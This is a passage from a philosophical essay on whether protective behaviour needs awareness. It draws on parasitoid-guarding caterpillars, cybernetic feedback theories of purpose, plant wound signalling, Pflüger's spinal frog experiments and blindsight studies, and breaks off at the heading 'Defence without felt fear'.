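So the caterpillar's behaviour protects the pupae. It is harder to say whether protecting them is its function, and whose function that would be. Guarding caterpillars die without reproducing, so natural selection can't have favoured caterpillars for guarding unless it somehow helps their relatives. But selection could have favoured wasps that make caterpillars guard. In that case the caterpillar does the protecting, but the function belongs to whatever trait of the wasps causes the guarding, because that trait was selected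 in earlier wasps.

When Grosman and colleagues cut open caterpillars three or four days after the other larvae had come out, they found one or two live larvae still inside. They suspected that these remaining larvae control the caterpillar's behaviour and die without becoming adults. If so, the larvae that have the protective trait don't benefit from it either, although their siblings do.

The guarding might instead be a side effect of injury. Mohan and Sinu (2022), in *Is direct bodyguard manipulation a parasitoid-induced stress sleep?*, compare it to the inactive state that some invertebrates enter when hurt or ill. Caterpillars enter a similar state before a moult, when they also stop feeding and strike at painful stimuli. *A species-level taxonomic review and host associations of Glyptapanteles* describes a related idea, the usurpation hypothesis, that the wasps may benefit from defensive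 reflexes the caterpillar still has. The head-swings would then have the function of defending the caterpillar, even though they no longer benefit it.

There is evidence on both sides. In pilot experiments by Grosman and colleagues, injuring healthy caterpillars didn't turn them into guards, so injury alone is probably not enough. A guard also strikes at a light touch, whereas sleeping animals are usually hard to rouse. Mohan and Sinu suggest that a stress hormone makes the guards more sensitive, but they accept that the mechanism is unknown. Grosman and colleagues point out that even if the behaviour began as a side effect, selection would strongly favour wasps that brought it about more effectively. The behaviour could therefore have acquired a function in wasps later.

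Whichever explanation is right, the caterpillar doesn't seem to stay because of the cocoons. Parasitised caterpillars still hardly moved when experimenters removed the cocoons, and healthy caterpillars given cocoons kept feeding and walking. So a caterpillar can stand guard without responding to the thing it guards. This doesn't show that it experiences nothing when a stinkbug touches it.

### Reasons that nobody had

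The wasps benefit from leaving the caterpillar alive, because it fights off predators, but they don't plan this. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term *free-floating rationale* for a reason that explains why a trait is the way it is, although nobody ever had that reason in mind. One of his examples is the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food that its foster parents bring. The chick doesn't need to know this, and neither did any designer. On Dennett's view, a biologist who works out the reason discovers something that was already true.

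Claims about free-floating rationales can be wrong in ways that mere figures of speech can't. If cuckoos had always done just as well in a full nest, for example, getting more food wouldn't be the reason they empty it. This is a reply to the objection that a reason nobody has isn't a reason at all, though such a rationale certainly isn't a reason in the sense of something that someone weighs up before acting.

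Jerry Fodor raised a harder problem. Suppose that stronger eggshells were always heavier too. A person could choose shells for their strength and ignore their weight. Fodor argued that natural selection, which has no mind, can't favour a trait for one of two properties that always go together. But selection can favour shells for their strength without a mind if only strength makes a difference. A light, strong shell would have held under the parent bird, while a heavy, brittle one would have broken. Millikan's correlation condition relies on this kind of causal difference, which exists whether or not anyone knows about it.

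A biological purpose can conflict with a person's own. Millikan gives the example of someone who tries not to blink. A man whose doctor is putting drops in his eye, for instance, may want to keep the eye open but blink anyway. The reflex has the purpose of protecting his eye even while he is trying to stop it. He may also know that this is its purpose, so knowing what a movement is for is not enough to make it something he does for that purpose. Millikan doesn't think the two purposes are fundamentally different, since she explains people's purposes through selection as well.

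People may expect a mind behind every function partly because they know artefacts so well. Wright pointed out how similar it sounds to say that a porcupine's spines are for protection from predators and that the spikes on a gate are for keeping out intruders. Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, argues that an artefact gets its function from somebody's intention, whereas a natural trait is for protection only if it has actually protected organisms in the past. A fire escape is for escaping from fire even if there is never a fire, and a perpetual motion machine has a function even though it could never perform it. But the pattern on a moth's wings has the function of camouflage only if it has hidden moths.

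### Why function doesn't require awareness

The argument that a trait can be for protection without anyone being aware of it has three premises:

1. A trait has the function of protecting something if earlier instances of the trait did so, and this explains, through natural selection, why the trait exists now.
2. Earlier eggshells protected embryos, and this helps to explain, through natural selection, why birds lay eggs with hard shells now.
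3. None of this required anyone to be aware that eggshells protect embryos.

It follows that eggshells have the function of protecting embryos, and that this doesn't depend on anyone's awareness.

Cummins would reject the first premise, but on his account a shell's contribution doesn't depend on awareness either. Someone who thinks, like Bedau, that functions involve value could add that the protection must be good for the chick, but staying alive can be good for a chick whether or not anyone has thought about it.

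The second premise is a claim about evolution, and the case of the falcons makes it plausible, since parents that laid thin-shelled eggs lost their chicks. Minds sometimes play a part in selection, for example when a peahen chooses a mate. Garson replies that even then, a trait's function depends on how the trait was selected, not on what anyone now thinks it is for. Someone who believes in a creator can accept the third premise too, because the premise is only that the explanation works without a creator, which is compatible with a creator having known what shells would do.

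A defender of the agent-or-designer version of the awareness requirement can accept the whole argument and still insist that having a function does not amount to having a purpose. This may be little more than a disagreement about words for eggshells, but it is a substantive one for behaviour, because an animal might have an end of its own as well as traits with functions. The argument also applies to a plover's broken-wing display. If earlier displays saved eggs and so helped the habit to spread, the display is for saving eggs. But a plover that has its eggs in mind and one that merely reacts to the fox could have inherited the display from the same ancestors, and it would then have the same function in both birds.

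## Goal-directed behaviour: protection that adjusts to the threat

A foam box protects eggs from the cold by slowing the loss of heat. It works the same way all night, and it would keep heat in even if the eggs were already too hot. An incubator with a thermometer and a heater also protects eggs, but its heater works harder as the air gets colder. An eggshell is like the foam box, since it doesn't thicken when a predator comes. A plover that turns when the fox turns is more like the incubator.

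In the 1940s, three scientists proposed that this kind of adjustment is central to purpose. If they were right, a thing can behave purposefully without being aware of anything.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between their current state and a goal. He and Bigelow set out this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943).

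In their scheme, behaviour is *active* if the behaving thing supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if negative feedback controls it, so that the thing's next action depends on how far it is from the goal.

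A torpedo that homes in on ships is teleological in this sense. A clock isn't even purposeful, although its maker had a purpose, because its movement doesn't head for any final condition. A snake's strike at a frog has a goal, but it is probably over before a signal from the snake's eye could reach its muscles and change the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore class it as purposeful but not teleological. The same seems to be true of a blink.

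As an example of feedback, suppose an incubator can both heat and cool, and its owner has chosen a set point of 37.5°C. Every few minutes, the incubator subtracts the air temperature from 37.5 to get the error, then changes the temperature by half the error. After the third correction, someone opens the lid and lets cold air in.

| Air temperature (°C) | Error | Correction | New temperature (°C) |
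|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 35.5 |
| 35.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 36.5 |
| 36.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 37.0 |
| 34.0, after the lid opens | 3.5 | +1.75 | 35.75 |

The incubator's rule uses only the error, which is the difference between the set temperature and the measured one. It needs no information about the cause, such as an open lid, so the same rule also works for a draught, a power cut or a cold night.

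Feedback can make an error worse if the correction is too large. If the correction is *k* times the error, the remaining error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. Here *k* is 0.5, so each correction halves the error. If *k* were 2.5, each correction would multiply the error by −1.5. Air that started 4 degrees too cold would become 6 degrees too hot, then 9 degrees too cold, and the eggs would die. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this overshooting to a symptom of disease in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. As a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

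They also distinguished following a target from predicting its path. An amoeba moves towards wherever the source of a stimulus is at the time, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be.

They mention awareness only to explain where we get the concept of purpose. They say it comes from our awareness of voluntary activity, because someone who lifts a glass chooses the goal and not the individual muscle contractions. Their definition doesn't mention awareness, and they call the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful, unlike a gun, which people merely use for their purposes. Their view therefore conflicts with the behaving-thing version of the awareness requirement, and probably with the agent-or-designer version too, since they don't base the torpedo's purpose on what its engineers intended.

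### Marbles, pendulums and thermostats

The philosopher Ernest Nagel described two signs of a goal-directed system. Its behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens to keep it from that goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau illustrates both with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

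A marble in a bowl also shows both signs. It rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if someone pushes it away. A pendulum behaves similarly when gusts of wind disturb it. Nagel admitted that if such things counted, almost every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless.

He therefore added a third requirement, that the variables controlling the system be independent of each other. When the marble is at a given height on the side of the bowl, gravity and the slope fix the force pulling it back. In the incubator, by contrast, heater output depends on air temperature only because the heater is connected to the thermometer. If someone disconnected them, any air temperature could occur together with any heater output.

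Bedau tries five ways of making this requirement precise and argues that each fails:

- *Any two independent variables:* A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the local temperature both affect how it swings.
- *Two independent restoring forces:* A steel pendulum with a magnet under it qualifies.
- *Two restoring forces that work together:* This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles respond to the blood and not to each other.
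- *Disturbance independent of correction:* This excludes pendulums, but also most real goal-directed systems, whose corrections have to match the disturbances.
- *Independence apart from the balance the system itself creates:* This was Nagel's final version. Bedau replies that a marble also stops returning if someone shatters the bowl, so its balance depends on how the system is put together too.

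Bedau blames these failures, as he did the problem of the stick caught in the stream, on trying to define goals without mentioning value. But the 1943 scheme suggests another way to exclude the marble. The marble rolls back with energy from the push that sent it up the side, so its behaviour isn't active and can't count as purposeful. By contrast, the cold air that switches on an incubator's heater doesn't supply the heater's energy.

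This also excludes pendulums, but it doesn't exclude a candle flame, which recovers its shape after a draught by burning its own wax. Few people would say that a flame has a goal. The incubator differs from the flame in having one part that measures the error and another that responds to the measurement. That difference seems important, but it concerns what is inside the system, and Nagel wanted a definition based on behaviour.

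### A plant that defends its unbitten leaves

Plants are a harder case than marbles. When a caterpillar bites one leaf of thale cress, a small weed that biologists often study, leaves it hasn't touched also become better defended. Roughly, this is what happens:

1. *Wound:* The caterpillar's jaws break cells, and glutamate, a common amino acid, leaks out of them.
2. *Spread:* The glutamate opens channels in the membranes of other cells, and calcium flows in. The rise in calcium travels along the veins at about a millimetre a second and reaches other leaves within a few minutes.
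3. *Hormone:* Cells in those leaves make more jasmonate, a hormone involved in defence.
4. *Genes:* The jasmonate leads the cells to destroy proteins that had kept defence genes switched off.
5. *Defence:* The leaves make chemicals that poison insects or interfere with their digestion.

In 2018, Masatsugu Toyota, Simon Gilroy and colleagues filmed calcium spreading through plants they had engineered to glow when calcium levels rose. Putting glutamate on a leaf set off a wave similar to the one caused by a feeding caterpillar. In plants that lacked two of the glutamate receptor-like channels, the signal to distant leaves was much weaker.

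The plant's response is somewhat plastic, since wounds in various leaves can trigger it. It is also persistent in a way, because further bites renew the signal, which fades if the chemicals drive the caterpillar off. The plants without the channels show that the response also meets Nagel's requirement. No general law of nature makes a wound in one leaf raise the defences of another, so the connection depends on how the plant is built.

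The error that the plant corrects is harder to identify, because the steps above don't include any comparison between the amount of damage and a target level. In this respect the plant is less like an incubator than a sprinkler that runs as long as there is smoke. The distant leaves prepare before the caterpillar arrives, but they don't predict its path as a cat predicts a mouse's.

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) offer an account that may suit plants better. They define goal-directed activity as activity that can go right or wrong, and their main example is also a protective response to a wound. Blood starts to clot when an injury exposes collagen, a protein in the walls of blood vessels. The cells that start the clotting respond to a short sequence of amino acids in the collagen and have no receptors for injury as such. Hill and colleagues call this sequence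 a *marker* because it reliably indicates an injury.

Relying on a marker makes mistakes possible. A clot can form when it shouldn't and block an artery. The glutamate in the thale cress seems to be a marker too, and when an experimenter applied it to a leaf, the leaf raised a false alarm. A marble can't raise a false alarm, so this account explains quite well why it seems different from the clot and the cress.

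Hill and colleagues explicitly avoid linking correctness to intention or consciousness. They start from goals that keep an organism alive, such as fighting infection. But an account of mistakes needs a standard of correctness, and one can still ask why clotting in a healthy artery is a mistake and not just another thing blood does. Under selected-effects theory, the answer is that clotting exists because it stopped earlier animals from bleeding to death. If Hill and colleagues accepted that answer, their account of goals would depend on an account of functions.

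### The objections of Taylor and Scheffler

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the feedback account that Wiener had recently made famous. He argued, among other things, that the 1943 paper defines behaviour too broadly, as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. By that definition, a still object would be behaving whenever other things moved around it, as a caprock would when the slope below it crumbled.

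He also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo hits a ship, but it also uses up its fuel and makes a noise. Perhaps we call hitting the ship its goal only because we know what navies use torpedoes for.

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* contained Taylor's comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor. Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car chasing a man to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a system of sensors and mechanical controls was steering it.

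There may be no difference between a human driver and a mechanical car if we only want to predict where the car will go in the next few seconds. But a driver who wants to kill one particular man will probably brake on seeing that he is chasing the man's brother instead. Whether the mechanical car stops depends on whether its sensors pick up a difference between the brothers. The same chase can therefore have different targets under different descriptions, and watching a single chase may not reveal which description matters.

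Taylor held that purposeful behaviour involves a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but he did not require either to be conscious. In his broad sense of "belief", a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor rejected the feedback account on the ground that a torpedo has no beliefs or desires at all, conscious or not.

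In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further problems. One is that what an animal is after may not exist. A cat can wait at a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. If purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal, the cat isn't behaving purposefully, because an absent mouse sends no signals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. Protection raises the same problem, since a guard can watch over a crate after thieves have emptied it.

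A defender of the feedback account can reply that the goal is what the animal *would* reach if conditions were right. The cat would catch a mouse if there were one. Tugby, in *Teleology*, regards failure to reach a goal as the most serious difficulty for feedback theories, and he answers it by appealing to powers. A power is a real property a thing has now but may never exercise. Salt, for example, can dissolve in water even if it is never put in water. But Tugby thinks powers are themselves directed at ends. If he is right, a defender who gives this reply abandons the original aim of explaining goals in purely mechanical terms.

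The other problem Scheffler raises is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. A plover's display might be aimed at getting the fox away from the eggs, or away from that patch of ground, or only at keeping it a few metres behind the bird. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, for example by moving the eggs, but they can't always narrow them to one, because two outcomes may occur together in every test anyone can devise.

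Experiments can sometimes distinguish a behaviour's goal from its function, as in a case Larry Wright discussed. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they follow the light, so Wright concluded that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them fairly constant. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha corrects this, saying that the function is more likely to be something like avoiding predators.

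If Okasha's correction is right, the movement protects the plankton and has that function, but its goal is a certain level of light. So a behaviour can have the function of protection and regulate itself by feedback without being directed at protection. This fits Yin's modern defence of the feedback account, *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, which argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. On this view, a plankton animal controls the light it senses, and its safety is a consequence.

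Wimsatt observes in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that Taylor's and Scheffler's objections are mainly to treating a system as a black box, that is, considering only its inputs and outputs. These objections leave open the possibility that feedback explains purpose when we also consider the system's internal workings.

### Where the goal comes from

Okasha thinks we should examine a system's internal workings, partly because persistence isn't typical of human purposes. People pursue something for a while and then change their minds or give up. We still regard their behaviour as purposeful because of what was in their minds, not because it resembles temperature regulation.

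He suggests that goal-directed processes may have something in common if each depends partly on an inner state that represents the goal. A system could compare this state with the actual state of things and act to reduce the difference. The inner state need not be conscious, since an incubator's setting might qualify.

Philosophers sometimes distinguish an *explicit* goal, which the animal represents, from an *implicit* one that its behaviour converges on because of how the animal is built. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, seem to have at least an implicit goal. They take long detours to reach prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Okasha reports that, although the detours look planned, experiments point to a simpler explanation, in which the spider chooses each direction by checking for horizontal lines in its view.

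This distinction also helps with Scheffler's missing mouse. A man can stay up all night to protect his house from ghosts. Since there are no ghosts, his behaviour can't converge on keeping them out, so he probably has to represent that goal to have it. A cat's goal could be implicit if its movements would lead to mice often enough.

Some processes that people call goal-directed may not involve a representation. A tadpole grows into a frog by a reliable but adjustable process, and Okasha notes that it is controversial to say that its genes represent the frog. If these processes share no inner feature, he thinks we should conclude that they don't form a single natural kind. We may group them together only because they remind us of someone pursuing a goal. The incubator would still warm up after someone closed the lid, but it might have nothing deeper in common with the tadpole.

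The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock argue that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from outside itself. On their theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a larger "field" surrounds the thing and guides it without fully determining what it does. In an embryo, for example, a gradient in the activity of certain genes directs the cells within it. The theory applies equally to living and non-living things. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), McShea and Babcock warn against forcing questions about goal-directedness into either-or choices.

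The theory suits the plant's distant leaves fairly well, since the signal that directs each cell comes from outside it. Neither the cell nor a field of this kind has to be aware of anything. But García-Valdecasas objected in 2025 that the theory is too permissive to make sense of purpose in biology. Someone might agree because the bowl surrounds the marble and guides it to the bottom, and it isn't obvious why the bowl and gravity wouldn't count as a field.

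Barandiaran and Rama require much more in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. An animal must begin an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or try another strategy, and stop appropriately, for example by registering success and moving on, or by giving up coherently. They connect these requirements to the way living things maintain themselves, an approach rooted in the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who also criticised cybernetics.

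A plover might meet all three requirements if it approaches a fox, intensifies its display when the fox turns away, and flies off once the fox is far from the nest. The incubator can adjust, but it does nothing to maintain itself and would keep warming eggs until it broke down. None of the requirements includes conscious experience, though registering success could involve awareness in the sense of available information.

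Goals also help determine what a part is for. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini update Boorse's view that functions are contributions to goals. They require the contribution to be regular, and they list an organism's goals as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A part can have a function without being goal-directed itself. Okasha similarly notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is.

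In this account, organisms pursue goals by spending energy and resources, and can do so without being aware of those goals. But reproduction is a "goal" in a different sense from an incubator's set point of 37.5°C. The incubator measures how far the temperature is from the set point, while a plover doesn't need to measure its reproductive success.

### The dispute over conscious plants

Tugby thinks his house plants are arguably goal-directed, but he doesn't think this makes them purposeful agents. The botanist Anthony Trewavas, whom Okasha cites, goes much further and argues that plants are literally intelligent, and some researchers have suggested that they are conscious.

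In 2019, the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued that plants neither have consciousness nor need it. They relied on a survey by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who concluded that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have brains complex enough for consciousness. Plants have no neurons. Taiz and colleagues explained adaptive behaviour such as wound defence by natural selection, which could favour plants that responded usefully whether or not they felt anything.

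The philosopher Paco Calvo, writing with Trewavas and František Baluška, replied that this approach assumes consciousness requires something like an animal's brain. They proposed that a plant might be conscious because its cells and vessels integrate information across the whole body. Their proposal draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another and doesn't require neurons.

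Calvo and his colleagues are right that a lack of neurons rules out plant consciousness only if consciousness needs neurons. Describing the plant's response in chemical terms doesn't rule it out either, because scientists can also describe much of human brain activity that way. But the wound response gives little support for consciousness. Its known steps would protect the leaves whether or not the plant felt the bite, and blood clotting shows that a wound can set off a well-adjusted response without anyone having to feel it. Supporters of plant consciousness also cite the finding that anaesthetics stop Venus flytraps from closing, which is weak evidence because anaesthetics affect cell membranes generally, and a flytrap needs working membranes to close whether or not it feels anything.

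## Protective movements without conscious experience

It is hard to test whether a plant needs consciousness to defend itself, because nobody knows how to remove consciousness from a plant. Nineteenth-century physiologists thought they could do this with an animal, usually a frog, by taking out its brain. They then watched whether the animal still protected itself.

### Pflüger's frog

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published a book of experiments on decapitated frogs. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, describes the most famous of them as later textbooks taught it:

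1. Destroy the frog's brain, hang the frog from a hook and touch its thigh with paper soaked in acetic acid.
2. Note which foot it uses to wipe the acid away.
3. Rinse the frog and wait five minutes.
4. Cut off that foot and apply the acid again.

If the foot it would normally use has been cut off, the frog will typically use another foot or rub its thigh against any surface within reach. William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, writes that the stump first makes useless movements, and that many frogs then pause, "as if for deliberation", before wiping the spot with the other foot.

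The English physiologist Marshall Hall had already explained the first wipe as a reflex, in which a signal passes from the skin through the spinal cord to the muscles without any act of will. Pflüger and his English ally George Henry Lewes thought this couldn't explain the second wipe. As James puts their argument, if acid set off the right leg as a trigger sets off one barrel of a shotgun, then after the foot was amputated the stump would wave in the air and the left leg wouldn't move. But if the leg moved in order to remove the acid, the frog would naturally try something else when the first attempt failed.

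They concluded that the spinal cord has a mind of its own. Pflüger called it consciousness, while Lewes preferred to speak of sensation and volition. Their reasoning has two premises:

1. Keeping to an end while changing the means is a sign of consciousness.
2. A frog without a brain does this.

James used much the same test for mind in general, asking whether a thing finds another way to its end when its path is blocked. He wrote that iron filings will press for ever against a card held between them and a magnet, while Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. He did not say whether the frog met this test.

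### What the frog could do without its brain

The second premise depends on how much of the brain the experimenter removed, and early reports were often vague about this. James went through the frog's nervous system from the bottom up:

| What is left | What the frog does |
|---|---|
| Spinal cord only | Wipes off acid, but lies flat, doesn't breathe and can't turn over |
| Cord, medulla and cerebellum | Also breathes, swallows, crawls and turns over |
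| Everything except the cerebral hemispheres | Also swims normally and avoids obstacles it sees, but rarely moves unprompted and shows no hunger or fear |
| Whole brain | Looks for food and tries various ways to escape |

The most impressive feats belong in the third row. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz put an inverted glass jar in the path of a frog swimming up for air. The frog went back down, came out under the rim and swam to the surface. Klein calls this astonishing for an animal that lacks a brain, but James makes clear that Goltz had removed only the hemispheres. The change of feet, by contrast, survives even when only the spinal cord remains, as William Rutherford reported in 1871.

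### Lotze's habits and Lewes's dilemma

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied to Pflüger that the frog's nervous system had undergone a kind of training while the brain was intact. A pianist can find the keys while thinking about something else because she once practised with attention. If the frog's spinal cord had been trained in a similar way, its wiping movements could serve a purpose without any consciousness guiding them now.

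Spinal frogs cope with problems they are unlikely to have met before. If someone lays the frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg to the same odd position and wipes. Lotze could say that the frog had learned a general skill of reaching any part of its own skin, or, after Darwin, that natural selection had built the skill in. Either way, he would have to give up the idea that the cord merely repeats old movements.

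Lewes thought his opponents had to either grant sensation and will to headless frogs or deny them to whole ones, because he expected to find whatever behaviour they chose as the sign of sensation and will in a decapitated animal too. In one experiment he cut the spinal cord of an otherwise intact frog halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of its body, the frog crawled on its front legs and dragged its hind legs. When he irritated the hind legs, they moved as if to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if stillness proved the hind legs had no will, it also proved the front legs had none.

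This shows that stillness is a bad test, but the two halves of the frog differ in other ways. The front half is still connected to the brain, and a frog with its brain intact goes looking for insects when nothing has touched it. Lewes originally counted such spontaneous action as a sign of will. He later dropped this criterion, partly because he thought actions called spontaneous also have an internal or unnoticed stimulus.

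### Huxley's insensible machine

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley accepted the experiments but drew the opposite conclusion. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he begins with a man whose spinal cord is severed in the middle of the back. The man feels nothing if his feet are cut or burned, yet his legs draw up if someone tickles his soles. Huxley reasons that since a man's cord isn't conscious when separated from the brain, a frog's probably isn't either.

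Huxley granted that the frog's wiping was as purposive as anything it could do if it were whole and able to reason, but he insisted that the frog "is not acting from purpose" and is "a mere insensible machine". He used "purposive" for movements that suit an end and reserved acting *from* purpose for conscious creatures. This is close to the behaving-thing version of the awareness requirement, with awareness understood as experience.

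But the man can only report what reaches his brain. If the lower part of his cord had experiences of its own, he would not know. Huxley admitted that he could not refute by logic anyone who believed in such experiences, but replied that there was no evidence for them. Lewes objected that Huxley had found a part that consciousness depends on, which did not show that the part was the organ of consciousness. Breathing, for example, stops when the medulla is destroyed, but it also requires lungs.

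Huxley then extended his conclusion to intact animals and people. He reasoned that if so much can happen without consciousness, perhaps consciousness never affects behaviour and only accompanies the body's work, as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive. James pointed out that arguments of this kind can "level up or level down". Huxley reasoned from the unconscious spinal cord that the brain might work just as mechanically, whereas Pflüger and Lewes reasoned from the conscious brain that the cord must be a little conscious too.

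James thought there was evidence against the view that consciousness, like a locomotive's steam whistle, has no effect on what the body does. Consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes habitual, which makes sense if it helps select what we do. Burns and suffocation also hurt, while food and rest please us. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have matched them to what harms and helps us, and being burned could just as easily feel pleasant. This is a good reason to doubt that pain is useless in a whole frog, but it doesn't help decide whether a spinal frog feels pain at all.

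Klein argues that no experiment could have settled the dispute, because an experimenter has to assume that some behaviour indicates consciousness before looking for it. Physiologists came to accept Huxley's view around the end of the nineteenth century because the search for reflex mechanisms was producing results. By 1911, Walter Cannon's laboratory manual at Harvard included Pflüger's experiment with the remark that "Purposive movements are not necessarily intended movements" and an explanation much like Lotze's.

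### How the spinal cord finds the irritant

In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman put an irritant on the foreleg of spinal frogs and moved that leg to different positions relative to the body. This moved the irritated skin, so a fixed wiping movement of the hind leg would have missed it, but the hind foot still reached the irritant.

The spinal cord must therefore combine information about which patch of skin is irritated with information about where the leg is. If signals about the leg's position help to shape the movement, the frog whose leg was held straight up doesn't need to have practised with its leg at that angle.

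Fukson and colleagues wrote that the frog takes into account the "scheme of its body", but their result doesn't require an inner map, since signals from the leg could adjust the wiping movement directly. Later experimenters placed an obstacle in the path of the wiping leg. When the leg struck it, touch signals from the skin triggered an extra movement that carried the leg around it. Harder collisions produced stronger corrections, but the correction always lasted about the same time and was added to the wipe already under way. So behaviour that looks inventive can come from a few standard movements combined in different ways.

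Something similar may explain Pflüger's frog. While the acid stays on the skin, it keeps stimulating the nerves, and prolonged stimulation could eventually make the other leg move. That would also explain the pause. It would answer the shotgun argument by showing how a mechanism can produce the second movement, but it wouldn't show that the mechanism works without feeling.

### Defensive movements from electrodes

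The cerebral cortex also has areas that contribute to self-protection. In monkeys, one such area contains cells that respond both to a touch on the face or arm and to the sight of something near the spot touched. Dylan Cooke and Michael Graziano stimulated this area electrically for about half a second at a time. Depending on the site stimulated, a monkey might shut its eyes, turn its head away and raise a hand beside its face as if to block a blow. The movements closely resembled the monkeys' reactions to a puff of air on the face.

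In 2004, researchers changed the activity of this brain area with drugs. Injecting a drug that made its cells more excitable strengthened monkeys' reactions to the air puff, and a drug that quietened the cells weakened those reactions. The area therefore contributes to ordinary defence, not only to the similar movements produced by stimulating it with an electrode.

An awake monkey might still have felt something unpleasant and defended itself against it. Graziano's group considered this unlikely, partly because they could also evoke such movements under anaesthesia. But in these experiments there was nothing to defend against, and the raised hand didn't track a threat. The movement has a protective function in the sense that an eggshell does. Stimulation shows that the brain can produce the movement without a threat, but not that it can respond sensibly to a threat without experience.

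A human reflex gives better evidence of adjustment. In 2012 Chiara Sambo, Giandomenico Iannetti and colleagues gave volunteers electric shocks at the wrist that made them blink. The blink was stronger when the hand was near the face, and weaker when a thin wooden screen stood between them. So the strength of even this involuntary movement depends on whether the face is exposed. But the volunteers knew where their hands were and could see the screen, so the experiment shows that the blink adjusts without voluntary control, not that it adjusts without awareness.

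### Obstacles that patients say they cannot see

People with damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, can lose sight in part or all of their visual field even though their eyes work. Some can still guess correctly where an object is while saying they see nothing, an ability known as *blindsight*. Unlike frogs, these patients can report on their experience.

Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) studied TN, a man who had lost the function of his primary visual cortex on both sides after two strokes. He behaved like a blind person and normally used a cane. The researchers asked him to walk without it down a corridor containing boxes and other objects, with someone following in case he fell. He went around all of them. The result is striking, but because the study tested one man in one corridor, it is hard to rule out that other cues, such as echoes, helped him.

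Christopher Striemer, Craig Chapman and Melvyn Goodale (2009) ran a more controlled test with a patient, CB, who could not see on his left side. He reached towards a target while obstacles stood at various positions on his blind or sighted side. The path of his hand changed with the positions of the obstacles, including those he couldn't see. In a second experiment, he had to wait two seconds with his vision blocked before reaching, and obstacles on his blind side no longer affected his path.

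Striemer and colleagues concluded that a visual route that bypasses the primary visual cortex can guide the hand in real time. CB could use information about the unseen obstacle for an immediate movement, but apparently not after the delay. By contrast, someone who sees a glass by her elbow can look away for two seconds and still avoid knocking it over.

### Whether blindsight is only poor sight

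The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that patients with blindsight see consciously, but very badly. In his view, they deny seeing because their experience is faint and unlike ordinary vision, and they are cautious about calling it seeing.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating what people can detect from what they are willing to report, shows how this could happen. Suppose an object's presence raises a noisy signal in the visual system. The signal averages 0 without an object and 1.5 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A patient who says "I see something" only when the signal exceeds 2.5 will say so on about 16% of the trials with an object. But if he has to choose which of two intervals contained an object, he will be right about 86% of the time by picking the one with the stronger signal. His sensitivity is the same in both tests, but his high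 threshold for saying yes makes it look as though he detects objects without seeing them.

Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied in the same year that a high threshold need not reflect caution. In the example, 2.5 could be the level at which a patient becomes willing to mention a faint experience, or the level at which he begins to have one. The percentages are the same either way. Michel and Lau accepted that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. They argued that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's ability to discriminate would suggest, and that this gap makes blindsight important.

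Their reply rules out inferring hidden experience from a strict threshold, but it also weakens the popular picture of a patient who acts on vision with no experience at all. CB's avoidance shows that visual information can guide his hand much better than it informs his reports, though it doesn't prove that he experienced nothing on his blind side.

### Defence without felt fear

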